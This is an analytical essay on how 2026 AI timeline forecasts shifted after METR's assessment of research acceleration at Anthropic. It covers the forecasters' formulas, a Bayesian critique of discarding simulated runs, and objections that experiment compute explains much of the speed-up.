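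These problems led the project to look for other ways to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two in August, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on how much AI companies earn. The first is their favourite. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, they assume that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put *u* at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up from an Automated Coder at 20:

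months to Automated Coder = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21

That gives May 2028. The least reliable input is the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April. The formula gives the spring of 2030 for a speed-up of 1.04x and September 2027 for 4x. In the full model, AI speeds up its own development, which shortens the later doublings and explains why Kokotajlo's median was earlier than May 2028.

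The forecasters fit a curve relating the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining scores from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on this scale. Because the curve predicts revenue from capability rather than from the date, slower compute growth automatically delays the revenue needed for Automated Coder.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. They are less independent than they appear, because all three rely on the same projections of compute, staff and algorithmic progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also says that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed what they already believed. The forecasters still disagreed widely about how late Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive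 by April 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by 2070.

### As fast as is technically feasible

The August update also specified that the forecast dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of the forecasters had ignored the possibility that governments would slow AI down, while the project's documentation implied that they had allowed for it. Some of the change in the dates since the start of the year may therefore come from the new assumption, but the amount is unknown.

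Under this condition, a law against large training runs would clearly void the forecast. The effect of a funding shortage is less clear. The projections have compute growing more slowly by 2030 partly because investors may not pay for more, yet a company short of funds is going slower than technology permits. By November the wording had become "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which settles the funding question but leaves "substantial" undefined. If a government made companies wait three months before using a new model for research, forecasters might disagree about whether to score the forecast or call it void.

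### METR's visit to Anthropic

In November the forecasts moved much further. METR had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team reviewed results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

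The main evidence comes from scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models' scores make this less plausible.

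METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check these judgements properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

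Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly caused by AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already met this test. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Few forecasts of AI's effect on research have such a definite threshold, but applying the test also depends on knowing what caused the increase.

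### Keeping only the runs that fit

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (Two to the power 0.8, METR's share for AI, is 1.74.) This was a surprise, because in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

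They kept the model but discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's figures, then took new dates from the remaining runs. The milestone also changed from Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, its median date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May made the dates later, because in most of the runs that had reached 1.7x, AI's effect was growing faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x between May and November.

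Several simpler extrapolations gave later results:

- the recent growth in AI's research judgement, continued in a straight line: July or September 2027
- the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out: late 2027
- the speed-up that staff report in their own work: mid-2028

In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

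Discarding runs is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence, but it treats METR's estimate as exact. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3x or 3x. Suppose that METR's finding was ten times as likely if AI's true effect was at least 1.7x as it was if the effect was smaller. The fast runs started with 4 per cent of the probability, so they should end with

0.04 × 10 ÷ (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 29 per cent

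Filtering gives them all of it. The factor of ten is invented, and a factor of 100 would give 81 per cent, but the February 2027 date assumes more certainty than METR expressed. Lifland and colleagues did not adopt it as their forecast.

A second difficulty is that the surviving runs are those whose settings happen to produce a large effect from AI. If the model missed the acceleration because its equations lack something, these runs match the data for the wrong reason and may soon become inaccurate. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

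Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He pointed out that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can move a forecast date a long way.

### Was it the AI or the experiments?

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed his mind. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that Anthropic has probably been adding a lot of experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, each can run more experiments, so a sensible company buys more chips for them. Ryan Greenblatt's model implies that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times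 as fast, even without any extra help from AI.

In that model, the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work that AI does. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli assumed that Anthropic had expanded compute in proportion to AI's help and found that AI then explained less than half of the acceleration. This roughly follows from the exponents, because labour supplies 55 per cent of the gain when labour and compute grow together, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

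Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps as much as Anthropic's researchers believe. In informal polls they reported working up to 12 times as fast, and his own explainer had used a figure of seven. By the formula, a sevenfold rise in labour speeds up software progress 2.9-fold, enough to offset the loss of 91 per cent of the company's research compute. Tadepalli suspects that few researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own staff, the median researcher would give up only 30 per cent of the team's compute to keep the latest AI. That implies that AI speeds up their work about 1.3-fold, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12 per cent faster.

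The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because the comparison was with using an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with working without AI. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger than 12 per cent. Multiplying his two figures, 1.24 for experiment compute and 1.12 for labour, gives about 1.4x. This matches METR's estimate when it included other companies' models but is well below the 1.9x for Anthropic alone.

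If AI's success led Anthropic to buy the extra chips, AI is still an indirect cause of the acceleration, which can continue for as long as the company can buy more. Progress should stay fast after compute stops growing if AI's own work is responsible for the acceleration, but slow down if experiments are. In that case, limits on research compute would be an effective way to delay AI milestones, as Tadepalli concludes.

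Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, had already raised a similar doubt. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought. He takes METR's findings as evidence against the extreme view that extra researchers barely help unless compute also grows faster. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of compute will eventually cap progress at several times today's pace, which the findings don't test. He was less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project seemed to be.

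Tadepalli's other objection is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time think AI will need data from other kinds of work, which even excellent AI researchers can't gather quickly. METR studied only AI research at one company, mostly through tasks with clear answers, so its findings shouldn't change those people's minds. Yet the forecast of a 35 to 65 per cent chance of expert-level AI at nearly everything before 2028 requires AI to go from automating research to general superiority within months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had described how it converts research ability to general ability as "very rough".
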